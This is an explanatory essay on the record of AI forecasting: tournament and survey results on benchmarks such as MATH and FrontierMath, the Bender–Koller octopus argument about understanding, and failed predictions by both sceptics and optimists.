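The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

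| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes become more likely if language models in general improve faster than expected, so the table is better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate failures. Both groups had thought that surprise unlikely, and the superforecasters had thought it very unlikely.

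### Did professional forecasters do better?

On AI, they did worse than the experts in the same tournament. Across all 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

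Some forecasts failed partly because people did not know what AI could already do. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters were 95% sure that no system would exceed 55% on MATH in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they made this forecast because they had failed to predict that result, and that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. The researchers who thought in 2022 that poker was still five years away made the same kind of mistake.

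Working in AI therefore did not by itself prevent poor forecasts. Steinhardt suspects that effort matters, because the experts he had earlier heard underestimate progress were chatting in hallways, while those in the tournament gave numbers and had some money at stake. People who volunteer for such contests may also be better informed than their colleagues.

Later forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a programming benchmark, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%, and too pessimistic about a hacking benchmark, predicting 62% when the result was 82%. Their largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI,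 Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

Forecasting is another ability that AI acquired earlier than expected. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on that benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably matched superforecasters.

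### Bender and Koller's octopus

No score can settle some claims about neural networks. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen anything above the water. Eventually it takes the place of one speaker and answers the other. The argument behind the story is roughly this:

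1. To understand a sentence is to connect its form, the words or signals, with what the speaker means to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives only form.
3. Nothing can learn the connection from form alone.
4. The model therefore does not understand language.

Bender and Koller also predicted, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, that the octopus would be exposed when someone asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions easily. That counts against likening them to the octopus, but perhaps not against the thought experiment itself, because the models have read a great deal about catapults and the octopus had overheard only two people.

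*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a version in which the speakers never notice the switch, and the octopus still understands nothing. In that version, no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) traces the conclusion to the definition in the first premise, under which a system that handles only form does not understand, no matter what it does. People can define understanding that way, but the definition then does not help a funder predict what a system will be able to do.

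Philosophers have most reason to dispute the third premise. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the story is most persuasive if words can only get their meaning through causal contact with things. A model might instead represent the world as a map represents a city, by having parts that relate to each other as the things they represent do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Researchers can match the numerical codes that language models give to words with the codes that image models give to pictures, and use the text codes to find the right visual concepts. A text model has therefore learned something about how visible things relate to one another. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that somebody who has seen the pictures still has to do the matching.

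The second premise no longer describes many leading systems, which also train on images or act in games and computer programs, and the argument was never about such systems. Language researchers surveyed in 2022 were evenly divided even about models trained only on text.

### Claims that have held up better

Complaints about reliability have held up better than most claims that neural networks lacked particular abilities. A system that gets 99 jobs in 100 right can set a record and still be useless where a single mistake does serious damage. In Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which used altered images. None of the leading models in Hong's 2026 tests met the standard for an employee.

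Whether a claim about driverless cars held can depend on how success is measured. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) expects the key measure of their success in the United States to be how often a person has to intervene. By that measure, a car that never hit anything could still fail if it kept stopping to wait for help.

The claim that networks need too many examples is still true of training from scratch. The 2016 survey noted that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times as many as the champion Lee Sedol had played in his life. Its respondents did not expect a system to beat the best players after playing only as many games as a person does until about 2034. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while someone who heard one word every second, day and night, for 80 years would hear about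 2.5 billion words.

The claim that neural networks learn slowly has largely failed for trained systems learning something new. The best evidence is GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games where the score depends on using as few actions as people do. Pretraining is expensive, but it has to be done only once for each model.

There is less evidence about learning after deployment. Critics point out that a language model's weights normally stay the same after its release, so it does not improve with experience as a person does. Developers still seem to improve their models mainly by releasing new versions. However, models can keep notes, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and the best entries in the 2024 ARC contest adjusted their weights during the test. So networks can learn while in use, at least over short periods. Hong's results fit the view that they learn less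 well on the job than employees do, but a model can fall short at work for many other reasons.

### The optimists' failures

Optimists as well as sceptics have made wrong predictions about AI. People remember and quote claims that AI would never do something once AI does it, so anyone who judges the debate by those quotations will think sceptics are always wrong. *Overly optimistic AI claims* quotes Elon Musk in 2015 as saying that complete autonomy for cars was probably less than two years away. In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Geoffrey Hinton said in about 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years.

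Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 such predictions, one per person, including 12 made since 2016. It counts Hinton's as a failure partly because one observer knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced by 2025. That is not quite what Hinton had predicted, since a system could read scans better than a radiologist without being able to do the rest of the job. But his advice to stop training radiologists did assume that a system that read scans better could do the whole job, mistaking performance on a benchmark for an ability.

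A list of failed predictions cannot show how often a group is wrong, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. Broader collections also have gaps. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people interviewed by one man in 2011 and 2012.

It helps when forecasters set dates for their predictions and check them later. Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI in 2018 and has scored them every January since. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) treated his scorecard as a corrective to the industry's promises, soon after the authorities ordered some driverless taxis off the streets. In the same scorecard, Brooks warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", but nearly three years later investors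 are still putting billions into AI.

The 32 milestones of 2016 are a fairer sample than any list of quotations, because Grace and colleagues chose them before anyone knew when they would be reached. By Alexander's count in 2023, the surveyed researchers had predicted six of them too early and six too late.
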